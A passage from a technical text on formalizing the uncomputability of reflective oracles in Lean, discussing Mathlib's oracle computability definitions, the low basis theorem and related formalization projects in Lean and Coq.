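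The results about how uncomputable reflective oracles are would take more to formalize. Mathlib's *Oracle computability* defines what programs can compute from deterministic oracles on the whole numbers. A reflective oracle doesn't fit this definition directly because it answers at random. But a name of one does, since we can encode its rational approximations as whole numbers, so we could already state that a name computes a solution to the consistent guessing problem.

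The low basis theorem also requires a numbered list of programs with oracle access and a halting problem for them. In February 2026, Park and Tanner Duve each had codes for such programs outside Mathlib. The Lean project for *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) has an evaluator for coded oracle programs and proves that the corresponding halting problem is not computable from the oracle. *Oracle Computability and Turing Reducibility in the Calculus of Inductive Constructions* (Forster, Kirst and Mück, 2023) develops oracle computability in Coq without a concrete machine model, working directly with the functions of a constructive type theory. This avoids much of the coding, but a proof about reflective oracles would have to connect those functions to the states and step rule used here.
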